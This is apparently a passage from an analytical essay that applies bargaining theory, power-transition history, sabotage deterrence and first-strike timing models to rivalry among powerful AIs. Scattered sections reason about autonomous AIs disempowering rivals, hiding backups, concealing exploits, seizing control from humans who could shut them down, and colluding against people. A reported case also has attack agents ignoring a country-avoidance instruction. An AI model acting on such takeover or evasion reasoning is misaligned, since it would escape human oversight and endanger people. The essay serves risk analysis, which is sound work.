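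Concessions can also eliminate the side that makes them. When the thing in dispute is itself a source of strength, as land is and computer chips would be, each concession makes the next one harder to refuse. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which this never leads to war, provided that small concessions change the balance of power only slightly. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the stake, and they start with half each. A can then demand another hundredth of the stake every period, and B will do no better by fighting than by giving in. After 40 periods B has a tenth, fighting for it is worth nothing, and A can take the rest without a war. An AI could lose its independence this way, because chips can be handed over in small enough amounts.

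War can be attractive even when relative strength isn't shifting, if peace requires expensive weapons. Suppose A and B share the stake equally, but each spends 0.3 per period to deter the other. Peace is then worth 2 to B, while fighting is worth 4 if the winner can disarm afterwards. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war. It could matter a good deal to AIs that had to use much of their computing power to watch each other.

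### Overtaking in the historical record

Political scientists linked war to shifts in power long before Fearon. In *World Politics* (1958), A. F. K. Organski argued that industrial growth changes the ranking of states faster than alliances can, and that war is most likely when a rising power that dislikes the existing order draws level with the leading one. His power transition theory implies that a large lead is safer than a close contest, which contradicts the idea that equal power keeps the peace.

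Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) added an explanation of why leading states decline. Their methods spread to other states, and the cost of defending their position grows faster than their income. Eventually the rules and borders of the system reflect a distribution of power that no longer exists. A declining leader can raise more money, give up some commitments or fight while it still can. Gilpin thought a great war had usually resolved the mismatch between the system's rules and actual power. In the worked example's terms, B's share of the stake has stayed at half while its chance of winning has fallen.

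Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980), using national income to measure power. They looked at pairs of leading contenders over periods of roughly twenty years. Major war broke out in five of the ten cases where one contender overtook the other, and in none of the ten where neither did. If overtaking made no difference, the chance that all five wars would fall among the cases with overtaking would be under 2 per cent. But several of the five belonged to the two world wars, so they are not independent evidence, and the other five cases of overtaking passed without major war.

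The best-known figures come from Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017), which counts 16 cases over five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Of these, 12 ended in war. Allison called this danger the Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growing power of Athens.

Allison's finding that twelve of sixteen rivalries between a rising and a ruling power ended in war is hard to interpret without knowing how often great powers fought anyway. Several of his cases come from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when great powers were seldom at peace, so almost any pair of rivals from that period would look like evidence for the Thucydides trap. Neither of the two cases after 1945, the Soviet challenge to the United States and the rise of Germany within Europe since the 1990s, led to war. Allison also chose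 the cases himself, and historians can reasonably dispute which power was rising and which was ruling in many of them.

Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino made a more basic objection to power transition theory in *Lost in Transition* (2009). They found that real transitions were rare and mostly peaceful, and that they were more often the result of great wars than the cause. Applying the theory also requires knowing which rising powers are dissatisfied. The United States overtook Britain's economy in the late nineteenth century without a war, but it is easy to classify a country as satisfied once we know it stayed peaceful.

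The First World War shows how hard these theories are to test. Germany was overtaking Britain, as power transition theory requires, but its leaders were more worried about Russia, which was growing faster. That makes Germany the declining side in Fearon's model. Germany would have had little reason to trust a Russian promise to behave modestly in the Balkans once Russia was stronger, and Fearon thinks this made German leaders readier to risk war. He doesn't think this was enough by itself to cause the war, because they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. A. J. P. Taylor believed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. If he was even half right, fear of decline has started more wars than the ambition of rising powers has.

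### Strength that shifts within months

The great powers took decades to overtake one another. AIs may do it much faster, partly because they can speed up the research that improves them. The evaluator METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

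This compares Anthropic with its own past. If its competitors have sped up equally, the balance between them has not changed. The danger comes when one developer speeds up and the others don't. Suppose two AIs start level, one doubles its strength every eight months and the other every sixteen, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. After a year, the faster AI has about a 63 per cent chance of winning. The slower one's chance has fallen by nearly 13 percentage points, about twice the tipping point in the worked example if each period there is a year.

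Faster shifts also leave less time to compensate the side losing strength. A year's share of the stake can make up for a fall of up to 6.7 points over that year. If the whole shift happens in one month, A can hand over only a month's share before the balance changes, which makes up for a fall of only about half a point.

Patience has a similar effect. A government that thinks mainly about the next election may value next year's benefits at only 0.7 times this year's. If war still means losing a tenth of the total stake, that government would put up with a sudden fall of 26 points. An AI that expected to exist indefinitely, and valued next year at 0.99 times this year, would attack over a fall of 0.6 points. Long-sighted rivals cooperate more in many games, but here they have more reason to attack because they give more weight to what they would lose in the future. AIs that act for themselves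 could therefore be more dangerous in this respect than AIs that serve impatient politicians.

More powers mean more pairs in which a sudden shift could occur. Five powers, for example, form ten pairs. If each pair independently had a 5 per cent chance a year of a shift past its tipping point, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one such shift each year. However, a third power might help a declining one keep its share, if the declining power could rely on that help the following year.

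Rivals also have to know that a shift is coming. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers to accelerate. That precaution is sensible, but it leaves competitors uncertain. A paper by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, introduced in Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, argues that most large, rapid shifts come from deliberate military investments, such as a nuclear programme, and that a visible investment need not lead to war because the threat of attack can deter it. But when a state might be investing in secret, its rivals may attack on suspicion, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003, and the suspicion may be wrong.

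Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply this history to the United States and China. A race could leave either country behind, start a war between them, or end with both losing control of the AI. They note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. One side's systems might already be compromised without its knowledge.

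Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would start a preventive war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear-armed country over what looks like harmless computing. James Fearon himself, in a more recent essay that they cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent attacker. If so, war would remain too destructive for any shift in relative strength to be worth fighting over. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a country could take such a risk again if a rival's AIs were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

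A race to superintelligence may itself produce the shifts in relative strength that make war tempting. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race, at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. When the states are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, the only stable outcome is that both race. If they think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both may prefer to pause, though each may need to trust the other to do the same. This is a problem for the claim that AIs will restrain each other, because such restraint needs several systems of comparable strength, and rivals of comparable strength have the most to gain from racing.

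### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states threaten sabotage to prevent a dangerous shift in relative strength without a war. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state might begin by spying on a rival's project and move on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data so that the finished model performs badly. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on the cooling systems or power supply, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

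Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers are already in this situation. Large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Burying them would take three to five times as long as building them above ground, and would still leave the project vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. States could make the standoff safer by telling each other in advance what they would attack and why, by putting data centres far from cities, and by allowing inspections that separate ordinary commercial AI from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to give states time to make such arrangements, but not to last for decades.

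In the worked example, sabotage that kept B's chance of winning at 0.5 would prevent a war. If B lost 0.1 by carrying it out once and the effect was permanent, B would lose much less than in a war. If B had to repeat it every period, its losses would total 1, the same as in a war. How long the effect lasts therefore matters as much as whether the sabotage works, and a developer with good backups might recover from a corrupted training run in weeks.

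Rendall and colleagues report that specialists disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI project. They cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably won't work, and a RAND paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack. If cyberattacks fail, the next step is to bomb a nuclear-armed country. A threat to do that is hard to believe when the target looks like any other data centre, and a rival will continue its project if it doesn't believe the threat.

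It is also hard to say when the threat should take effect. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, AI research can speed up gradually in the same buildings that serve ordinary customers, and each month's progress may look too small to justify an attack. Inspections would help, but a state that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its best work. If sabotage were easy and effective, Debs and Monteiro's argument suggests that states would use it more readily on suspicion alone, including against rivals who had done nothing unusual.

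MAIM is also a plan for governments that want to prevent anyone from reaching superintelligence first. It offers much less once several superintelligent systems exist. These systems could run in many places at once, so destroying a few data centres might not weaken them much. A system falling behind would also have to act against a rival already better at both sabotage and defence.

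## Whether striking first pays

Rivals who watch a leader pull ahead over several months have time to arm, find allies or sabotage its projects, but a sudden attack might leave them none. So premise 4, that no system can grow or strike too fast for the others to respond, could fail even if all the AIs grew at the same rate, if one could disable the rest before they had a defence ready.

### Attack, defence and timing

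The claim that attack has the advantage can be about cost or about timing. The political scientist Robert Jervis separated the two in 1978, as Garfinkel and Dafoe recount in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). The balance between attack and defence is about cost. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defences worth $1 million, defence has the advantage. First-strike advantage is about timing, and measures how much better a power does by attacking than by waiting to be attacked, given the forces both sides already have. Suppose two neighbours have heavily fortified borders, but each keeps all its bombers on a single open airfield. Neither could conquer the other cheaply, but whichever bombed first would destroy the other's air force.

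A large first-strike advantage can eliminate the bargaining range, the set of deals that both sides prefer to war. Suppose two equally strong AIs dispute something worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. If each has an even chance however the war starts, war is worth 0.4 to each, so both prefer an equal split. But if whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.7, starting the war is worth 0.6 to either of them. A deal would have to give each at least 0.6, and there is only 1 to divide. In this example, no deal is possible if striking first raises the chance of winning above 0.6. Unlike a preventive war, this kind of war can start when neither side is in decline.

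Leaders can also misjudge whether striking first pays. In 1914 European governments expected attackers to win quickly, but machine guns and barbed wire held their armies in place for years. Van Evera, in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), argues that war is more likely when conquest is easy, citing Europe and the United States since 1789 and ancient China. But Fearon, in the draft *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997), objects that scholars drew most of their hypotheses from the First World War and then tested them mainly on the same war. Fearon also suggests that an offensive advantage might make land wars less predictable, which would discourage cautious leaders from starting them.

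A larger advantage for attack may not always be worse, either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, and worst when attack has a moderate advantage rather than a large one.

### Secure retaliation

Although nobody has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, a country has little reason to strike first if its victim can still retaliate. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, and a surprise attack would destroy 95 of the victim's. The other five could still destroy five cities, so an attacker that cares about those cities would gain nothing by striking. During the Cold War, both superpowers kept some of their missiles on submarines, which were very hard to find. Each could therefore expect to retaliate after any first strike, and neither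 had to launch in a crisis for fear of losing its missiles. Many scholars think this is why the Cold War never became an all-out war between the superpowers. Copeland set this explanation against Waltz's argument about having two powers.

Missile defence does not easily protect against a large attack. Suppose each interceptor stops its target nine times in ten, and the defender has one interceptor for every missile. On average, one missile gets through in an attack of ten, and 100 get through in an attack of 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe, who modelled missiles fired at a warship, expect more spending on both sides to keep favouring the attacker. In a nuclear war this would help the side that retaliates, so an advantage for attack can help keep the peace by discouraging a first strike.

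These arsenals should still restrain AIs that serve governments, unless an AI learns to locate the submarines or stop the order to fire. An AI that acts for itself might not care about cities. It would fear retaliation only against something it valued, such as its data centres or their power supply, which people would probably depend on too. It might also keep hidden backups so that a first strike could not destroy it.

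### Hopf's challenge to polarity

If secure retaliation kept the peace, the number of powers may matter much less than Waltz or Deutsch and Singer thought. Hopf thought, as Copeland later did, that Waltz had relied on too few cases, so *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War* (Hopf, 1991) examines Europe from 1495 to 1559 instead. The system went from several powers to two in about 1521, but wars remained roughly as frequent.

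Hopf's explanation is that the balance between attack and defence had not changed. He defined this balance to include military technology, leaders' beliefs about strategy, and how much conquest strengthens the conqueror. The last is worrying if a conqueror could easily use captured data centres.

Hopf's evidence still compares only two short periods. An unchanged balance could explain why the frequency of war didn't change, but so could anything else that stayed the same, such as the ambitions of ruling families. Midlarsky and Hopf later disagreed about how to explain the finding in *Polarity and International Stability* (1993), and the summary of their debate describes Europe as having become marginally more stable with two powers. Hopf's evidence casts doubt on polarity as the main cause of war, but it is much weaker evidence for what the main cause is.

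### A race measured in days

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built their model around timing. Each AI first goes through a period of development, which they call takeoff. By the end of takeoff, the AI is pursuing its own goals and can plan an attack or a defence. They define an attack as anything that permanently disempowers a rival that has not yet completed a defence. The second AI begins takeoff some time after the first, and they call this delay its lag.

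If takeoff takes the same time for both, it drops out of the comparison. The leader ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose takeoff lasts 100 days, an attack takes 30 days to prepare and carry out, and a defence takes 10.

| Rival's lag | Leader attacks | Rival's defence would be ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | Day 130 | Day 125 | The rival survives |
| 25 days | Day 130 | Day 135 | The leader is alone |
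| 40 days | Day 130 | Day 150 | The leader is alone |

With a lag of 40 days, the rival is still in takeoff when the attack comes, so even an instant defence would not save it. The leader also wins whenever defence takes longer than attack, however small the lag. The rival's developers could help by doing some of the defensive work before they release it. If they had done six of the ten days' work in advance, the rival with a lag of 25 days would have survived with one day to spare.

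In this example a rival can be up to 20 days behind and still survive. If better AIs halved both the attack time and the defence time, that limit would fall to ten days, and the rival with a lag of 15 days would not survive. Speeding up attack and defence equally therefore helps the leader, unless the lag shrinks too. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend limiting AIs' access to resources because this would slow down attacks and defences without lengthening the lag.

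Nobody knows these times, so they also show how to work with probabilities. Someone fairly confident that the lag would be months and that attack and defence would each take days might put the chance that the leader ends up alone at 92 per cent or more. This figure illustrates the method and is not a forecast. But a lag of some months, like that of the best Chinese models, would be far too long for stability if attacks took days.

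### Reasons for a leader to hesitate

In the simplest version of the model, the leader attacks as soon as it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let the leader consider its chance of success. Suppose it values victory at 1, leaving its rival alone at 0.5, and a failed attack at 0.4, because the rival would stop trading with it. It should attack if its chance of success is above one in six. If a failed attack brought retaliation, and the leader valued that outcome at −10, it would need to be more than 95 per cent sure of success. Making failure worse for the attacker may therefore do more for peace than making attacks somewhat less likely to succeed.

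The simple version also assumes that the leader can only attack and the rival can only defend. Letting each side do both changes little. A rival that is 15 days behind and needs 30 days to attack would be ready 45 days after the leader finished takeoff, and the leader needs only ten days to defend itself.

Doubt about who is ahead matters more. An AI that may be behind has less reason to expect its attack to succeed and more reason to expect an attack from somebody else, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect it to defend itself first. Having more rivals also discourages a first strike, because the leader must divide its effort and beat every one of them to end up alone. If it has an 80 per cent chance against each of four rivals, and the outcomes are independent, it has only a 41 per cent chance of beating all four. A varied group is safer because if all four ran the same software, one flaw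 might defeat them all, and the leader's chance could be close to 80 per cent again.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that these measures have drawbacks. More projects would make it harder for humanity to decide not to build such AIs at all, and a method that makes one AI safe may not work on a very different one.

Their conclusion about doubt also depends on defence being possible. In the model, a completed defence stops all later attacks, so an AI that fears attack can protect itself by building one. If defence were hopeless or very slow, the same fear would be a reason to strike first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) examines this danger between one AI and the humans who can switch it off. If the AI would lose nothing by seizing control, peace is not stable, because the humans can foresee this and have reason to act first.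 A very patient AI with a 1 per cent chance of shutdown in each period would give up about 49 periods' worth of reward to remove the threat. Saklakov assumes that the AI's attempt always succeeds and does not model several AIs, but a rival that might attack could have much the same effect as a human with an off switch.

In every version of their model, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assume that attacks are certain to succeed or certain to fail, that there is only one round, and that the AIs cannot bargain. They suggest replacing certainty with a formula in which the leader's chance of winning depends on the computing power each side devotes to the conflict. A leader that devotes twice as much as its rival might win about 67 per cent of the time or 97 per cent, depending on how strongly the formula favours the side with more computing power.

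The restriction to one round probably makes rivals look safer than they are. Software acquires new flaws whenever somebody changes it, so a defence that works today may not work next year. If a rival had a 2 per cent chance of falling to an attack each month, it would have only about a 30 per cent chance of lasting five years.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave out bargaining because they doubt that a leader would keep its word. Their suggestion to keep AIs uncertain about one another's abilities makes sense if no deal is possible. But if deals are possible, Fearon's argument about private information suggests that this uncertainty could cause a war.

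### How more effort changes the balance

AI will probably let both attackers and defenders put more effort into finding software flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe modeled which side this would help. In their model, a system has a fixed number of flaws, each side finds some of them at random, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. The results below are for a system with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort.

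| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two are unlikely to find the same ones. Later the defender benefits, because it eventually finds and fixes them all. A border wall follows the same pattern, since an army can go around it until it is complete. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern wherever a defender can cover every route of attack and doing so defeats an attack. They also think automated tools may help defenders by leading both sides to the same flaws.

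This is encouraging for the long run, but less so if one flaw is enough to destroy a rival. When each side has found nine of the ten flaws, the attacker still has a 90 per cent chance of knowing the one the defender missed. If there were 1,000 flaws and each side had found 99 per cent of them, the attacker would almost certainly know at least one of the ten the defender missed. The defender would have to find nearly every flaw, and faster than new ones appeared. The model also leaves out first-strike advantage, which Garfinkel and Dafoe treat separately.

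### Attack and defence in late 2026

For software now in use, AI seems to be helping attackers more than defenders. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Over the summer, models from four leading companies broke into real systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords.

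*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes how one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack printer-management software. Starting from an empty workspace, the agents achieved their first break-in in under four hours, and the campaign reached 395 organisations. The agents used a cheap, freely available model and ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries. Ezra and Zhang were writing for an investment firm, which may profit from alarm about security. Still, attacks prepared in hours are a serious problem for organisations that take 7 or 30 days to install a fix. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, defence takes longer than attack, and the size of the lag no longer matters.

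But half of the victims were schools, and breaking into a school's print server is far easier than permanently disabling a superintelligent rival. By September, software makers had also been issuing fixes at record rates for months, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. An open letter quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) described a "defenders' window" for repairing weaknesses that had built up over years. The window may be short, since in December the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) called on all organisations to reconsider their risks.

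Some weaknesses take much longer to repair. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on, in the course of testing models it had not released. These are flaws in the mathematics itself, so they had always been there. The companies had told the US government, and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took this as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography was imminent. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the companies will not publish their methods.

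Both companies are hurrying to move their systems to the newer standards and expect to finish in the first half of 2027. That could be nearly seven months after the announcement, although their critical systems should be ready sooner. If an attacker could exploit such a weakness within 30 days, a defence this slow would fail even for a rival with no lag. Once the move is complete, attackers will no longer be able to use these particular weaknesses against either company.

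The two companies made their discoveries within months of each other, which suggests that neither is far ahead in this kind of research. A gap of months is very small by the standards of great powers, but in the worked example any lag of more than 20 days was fatal. People decided what to do with the findings, and they told the government and warned the public, which gave everyone else time to prepare. An AI acting for itself, and hoping to end up alone, would have had a strong reason to keep such a discovery secret until it had used it.

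## How the great powers of Europe managed their rivalry after 1815

In the decades after 1815, the great powers of Europe often gave up the advantage of surprise by telling one another their plans, even when they expected objections. They also held conferences on disputes that earlier generations would probably have fought over. Historians call this arrangement the Concert of Europe. It offers a second way for several powers to keep the peace, besides a balance of power, in which fear of what others will do restrains each state. Jervis's *From Balance to Concert* describes a concert as a system in which states also restrain themselves and do not take advantage of each other's moments of weakness.

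### The settlement of 1815

Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia defeated Napoleon in 1815, after more than twenty years of war between France and most of Europe. They let France keep roughly its 1790 borders but required it to pay 700 million francs and accept an army of occupation for up to five years. The army left in 1818, after three years, and France joined the other four powers at their meetings. The historian Paul Schroeder, in *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914*, credits the settlement with meeting the winners' main needs without humiliating the loser. It also resolved many smaller disputes in a network of treaties, which gave every government something to lose if the network broke down.

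The Congress of Vienna, where the powers negotiated most of this, also made central Europe harder to fight over. Weak states there had drawn stronger neighbours into wars for a century. The Congress joined the German states in a defensive league under Austria and Prussia and guaranteed Switzerland's neutrality.

In November 1815 the four winners agreed to meet regularly to discuss their common interests and how to keep the peace. They held four large congresses between 1818 and 1822. After that, governments mostly called their ambassadors together when a crisis arose.

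Diplomats of the time knew the concert's working rules well, though nobody wrote them down in one place. Territory could change hands only with the consent of the other great powers. No power should humiliate another, partly because a humiliated king might lose his throne to revolutionaries, who could then threaten the rest. Governments should confer before using force. When several powers intervened together in a smaller country, they usually promised to take no land, exclusive influence or special trading rights.

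Britain was a wary member. George Canning, its foreign secretary in the 1820s, joked that conferences were useless when the powers agreed and dangerous when they did not. He had some reason to worry, since the congresses of 1820 to 1822 had led Austria to crush revolts in Italy and France to crush one in Spain.

### Belgium, 1830 to 1839

The settlement of 1815 put Belgium under the Dutch king, William I, to form a barrier against France. In August 1830 riots broke out in Brussels, and by early October the rebels had driven the Dutch army out of the city and declared independence. William asked the other powers for troops. Russia and Prussia were inclined to help him, but France warned that it would send an army if Prussia did.

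The five great powers instead sent envoys to a conference in London, which opened in November with a call for a ceasefire. In December the envoys accepted that Belgium's union with the Dutch was over, although this meant giving up part of their own settlement. In January 1831 they proposed borders and made Belgium permanently neutral, so that no great power could use it against another. They also declared, in words Jervis quotes, their "firm determination not to seek" any territory or separate advantage there.

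France had to honour that promise within weeks. The Belgians elected a son of the French king as their king, but his father refused the throne on his behalf because Britain would not have accepted him. The Belgians then chose Leopold of Saxe-Coburg, a German prince with close ties to Britain.

William invaded Belgium in August 1831. A French army of about 50,000 marched in to help the Belgians, and the Dutch withdrew, but French soldiers were now in territory the other powers had meant to keep them out of. The French government tried to bargain over withdrawing its army, but Britain threatened war, and the French left by the end of September.

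The envoys drew up new terms that were less generous to Belgium. The Belgians accepted them in November 1831, but William refused. A year later Britain and France blockaded his ports, and a French army took the citadel of Antwerp from its Dutch garrison and then withdrew. Austria, Prussia and Russia refused to take part but did not resist. William gave in only in 1838, and in April 1839 all sides signed the final treaties. Belgium stayed at peace until Germany invaded it in 1914.

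The Belgian settlement took more than eight years, and threats or force decided several of the steps. Schroeder blames most of the difficulty on the Dutch and the Belgians. The conference helped the great powers by making retreat easier. When France withdrew from Belgium in 1831, its government could tell the public that it was keeping an agreement among five powers rather than giving way to Britain.

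### The road to the Crimean War

The Ottoman Empire was a harder problem, because it was weak and every great power cared who would gain if it collapsed. In 1852 France persuaded the Sultan to give Catholic monks privileges at Christian shrines in Palestine that Orthodox monks also claimed. Early in 1853 Tsar Nicholas I of Russia sent an envoy to Constantinople to reverse this. The envoy also demanded a formal right for Russia to protect the Sultan's millions of Orthodox subjects. The Sultan refused, because that right would have given Russia a permanent say in how he governed. In July Russian troops occupied Moldavia and Wallachia, two provinces under Ottoman rule in what is now Romania.

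As the rules required, envoys from Britain, France, Austria and Prussia then met in Vienna and drafted a note for the Sultan to send to the Tsar, in language vague enough for both to accept. Nicholas accepted it in early August, but the Turks, whom nobody had properly consulted, asked for changes. Nicholas refused to let the Sultan amend a text he had already accepted from four great powers. In September a newspaper published a Russian document that interpreted the note as granting nearly everything the Tsar's envoy had demanded, and Britain and France abandoned the note.

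The Sultan declared war in October. In November the Russian navy destroyed an Ottoman squadron at Sinope, which enraged the British public, and in March 1854 Britain and France declared war on Russia. Austria then threatened to join them unless Russia left the two provinces. Russia withdrew, but Britain and France invaded Crimea anyway to destroy the naval base at Sevastopol. Hundreds of thousands of soldiers died, mostly of disease.

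The Crimean War began even though the powers were still talking. In London they had arranged the affairs of two small countries, but in Vienna four of them were drafting terms for Russia, a fellow great power whose prestige was at stake. The peace of 1856 then broke the rule against humiliating a great power by barring Russia from keeping a navy in the Black Sea, on its own southern coast. Russia lost interest in defending the settlement of 1815 and stood aside when France defeated Austria in 1859 and when Prussia defeated it again in 1866.

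### What kept the peace until then

The older explanation is a balance of power. History News Network names Edward Vose Gulick and Henry Kissinger among the scholars who held this view.

Schroeder describes the European system after 1815 as a dual hegemony, with Britain leading in the west and Russia in the east, rather than a balance of power. Britain and Russia were stronger and much less vulnerable than the other three great powers, so nobody could have balanced them when they acted together. The others tolerated this because the two seldom used their full strength and left them smaller spheres of influence. Governments usually restrained one another by what Schroeder calls "grouping", drawing a state into joint talks and pressing it together to respect the treaties. In 1840, for example, the other four powers acted without France to save the Sultan from his rebellious vassal in Egypt.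 France prepared for war, found itself alone and backed down, and Austria and Prussia helped it do so with honour. Schroeder thinks governments accepted this system because the wars before 1815 had taught them that conquest would not make them secure.

Russia's conduct in 1829 is good evidence for him. Russia had just beaten the Ottoman Empire and could perhaps have broken it up, but left the Sultan on his throne. A believer in balancing could reply that Russia feared what Britain and Austria would do. The Crimean War lends this reply some support, since Britain and France defeated Russia while Austria threatened to join them. The agreement between Britain and Russia may have mattered most, more than either being too strong to oppose.

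Jervis looks instead at when concerts occur. He finds only three in modern history, from 1815 to 1854 (at full strength only until 1822), from 1919 to 1920 and from 1945 to 1946. Each followed a war against a state that had tried to dominate the rest. The winners of such a war dread another one, and they know their old enemy may exploit any quarrel between them. They are also fairly content, since they wrote the peace terms.

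He explains the effect with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Players who meet repeatedly may still cooperate, because a player who cheats today loses cooperation later. Suppose cooperation is worth 3 a year to each side, cheating a trusting partner is worth 5, and open competition is worth 1. If the partner notices after a year and never cooperates again, cooperating is the better choice for any government that values next year's benefits at least half as much as this year's. After a ruinous war, open competition might be worth −5, because it could bring another such war, and cheating might be worth only 4, because other states would help the victim. Cooperating is then better for any government that values next year's benefits at least a ninth as much as this year's.

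Early detection also makes cooperation easier to sustain. If the partner takes k years to notice cheating, a state does at least as well by cooperating when dᵏ is at least (cheating − cooperation) / (cheating − competition), where each word stands for the yearly benefit of that situation and d is the value of next year's benefits relative to this year's.

| Years before the partner notices | Lowest d in ordinary rivalry | Lowest d after a ruinous war |
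|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

Jervis gives great weight to frequent meetings and frank messages because they helped governments see what others were doing, and why, while there was still time to respond.

The effects of the war wear off as memories fade, and each government remembers its own sacrifices better than its partners'. Governments may also come to believe that their partners have no choice but to cooperate. According to Jervis, France and Britain both made this mistake over Spain in the 1840s. Tsar Nicholas I seems to have made it too when he assumed that Austria would stand by him because Russian troops had saved it from a Hungarian revolution in 1849.

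Two of Jervis's three concerts lasted about a year, which is a problem for his theory. He attributes the failure after 1919 largely to the withdrawal of the United States and Russia. After 1945, the division of Germany removed the common enemy, and with only two superpowers there was no strong third state to help a victim of cheating. Each explanation is sensible, but the theory remains largely untested because it has only three cases and two of them need special explanations.

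Sceptics doubt that the rules did much. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little influence of their own. The historian W. N. Medlicott, whom Jervis quotes, thought that "it was peace that maintained the Concert". Jervis replies that a wish for peace is not enough, because states that all want security can still frighten one another into war. Nicholas, for example, probably did not want to fight Britain in 1853 but ended up doing so.

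The Belgian case doesn't settle the argument, because France withdrew partly out of respect for the rules and partly because Britain threatened it. The record best supports the modest view that the rules helped powers back down with little loss when they already preferred peace, but could not restrain a power that thought its prestige or safety was at stake.

### Whether powerful AIs could form a concert

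For AIs, the first difficulty is that they will not have fought a common enemy, as the great powers had fought Napoleon. A failed takeover by one AI might give the rest a common fear, if they survived it. Governments that control AIs could share a fear of losing that control, much as the kings of 1815 shared a fear of revolution. Those kings largely gave up stirring up revolts in each other's countries, and governments might similarly agree not to sabotage the systems that keep a rival's AI under control. For AIs that act for themselves, however, the most obvious common fear would be of the people who can switch them off. A concert based on that fear could keep the AIs at peace with each other while being very bad for humans.

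In Schroeder's account, the system depended on members being satisfied with what they had, which would be hard to sustain among AIs. If one AI grew much faster than another, shares that suited both at the start would soon seem unfair to the faster one and dangerous to the slower one, so the members would need an agreed way to revise them. The Vienna system lost much of its ability to adapt after 1819, when the Austrian chancellor Metternich and his allies began using it to prevent political change. Schroeder thinks this left it able to manage crises but not to solve the problems behind them.

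The number of members is easier to get right. Five powers ran the Concert of Europe, and a few leading developers might produce about as many superintelligent systems. Jervis's reasoning suggests that a concert needs at least three members, so that if one attacks another, a third can help the victim. But in Schroeder's account, the strongest one or two members must also restrain themselves. A developer would have to train an AI to do this, since nobody could force it.

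AIs might exchange better information than diplomats did, perhaps by letting each other inspect their code or records. They would still want to hide some things, such as flaws they had found in each other's defences. Better information also helps only if the victim of cheating can respond. Jervis notes that cooperation is especially difficult when a single betrayal can destroy a state. In the worked example, the cheated partner punishes the cheat by ending cooperation, which it could not do if the betrayal had destroyed it. If an AI could disable all its rivals in a month, it would gain more by cheating than by staying honest, however patient it was. A concert of AIs would therefore depend on each having a defence that could survive a surprise attack.

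### Guarantees built into chips

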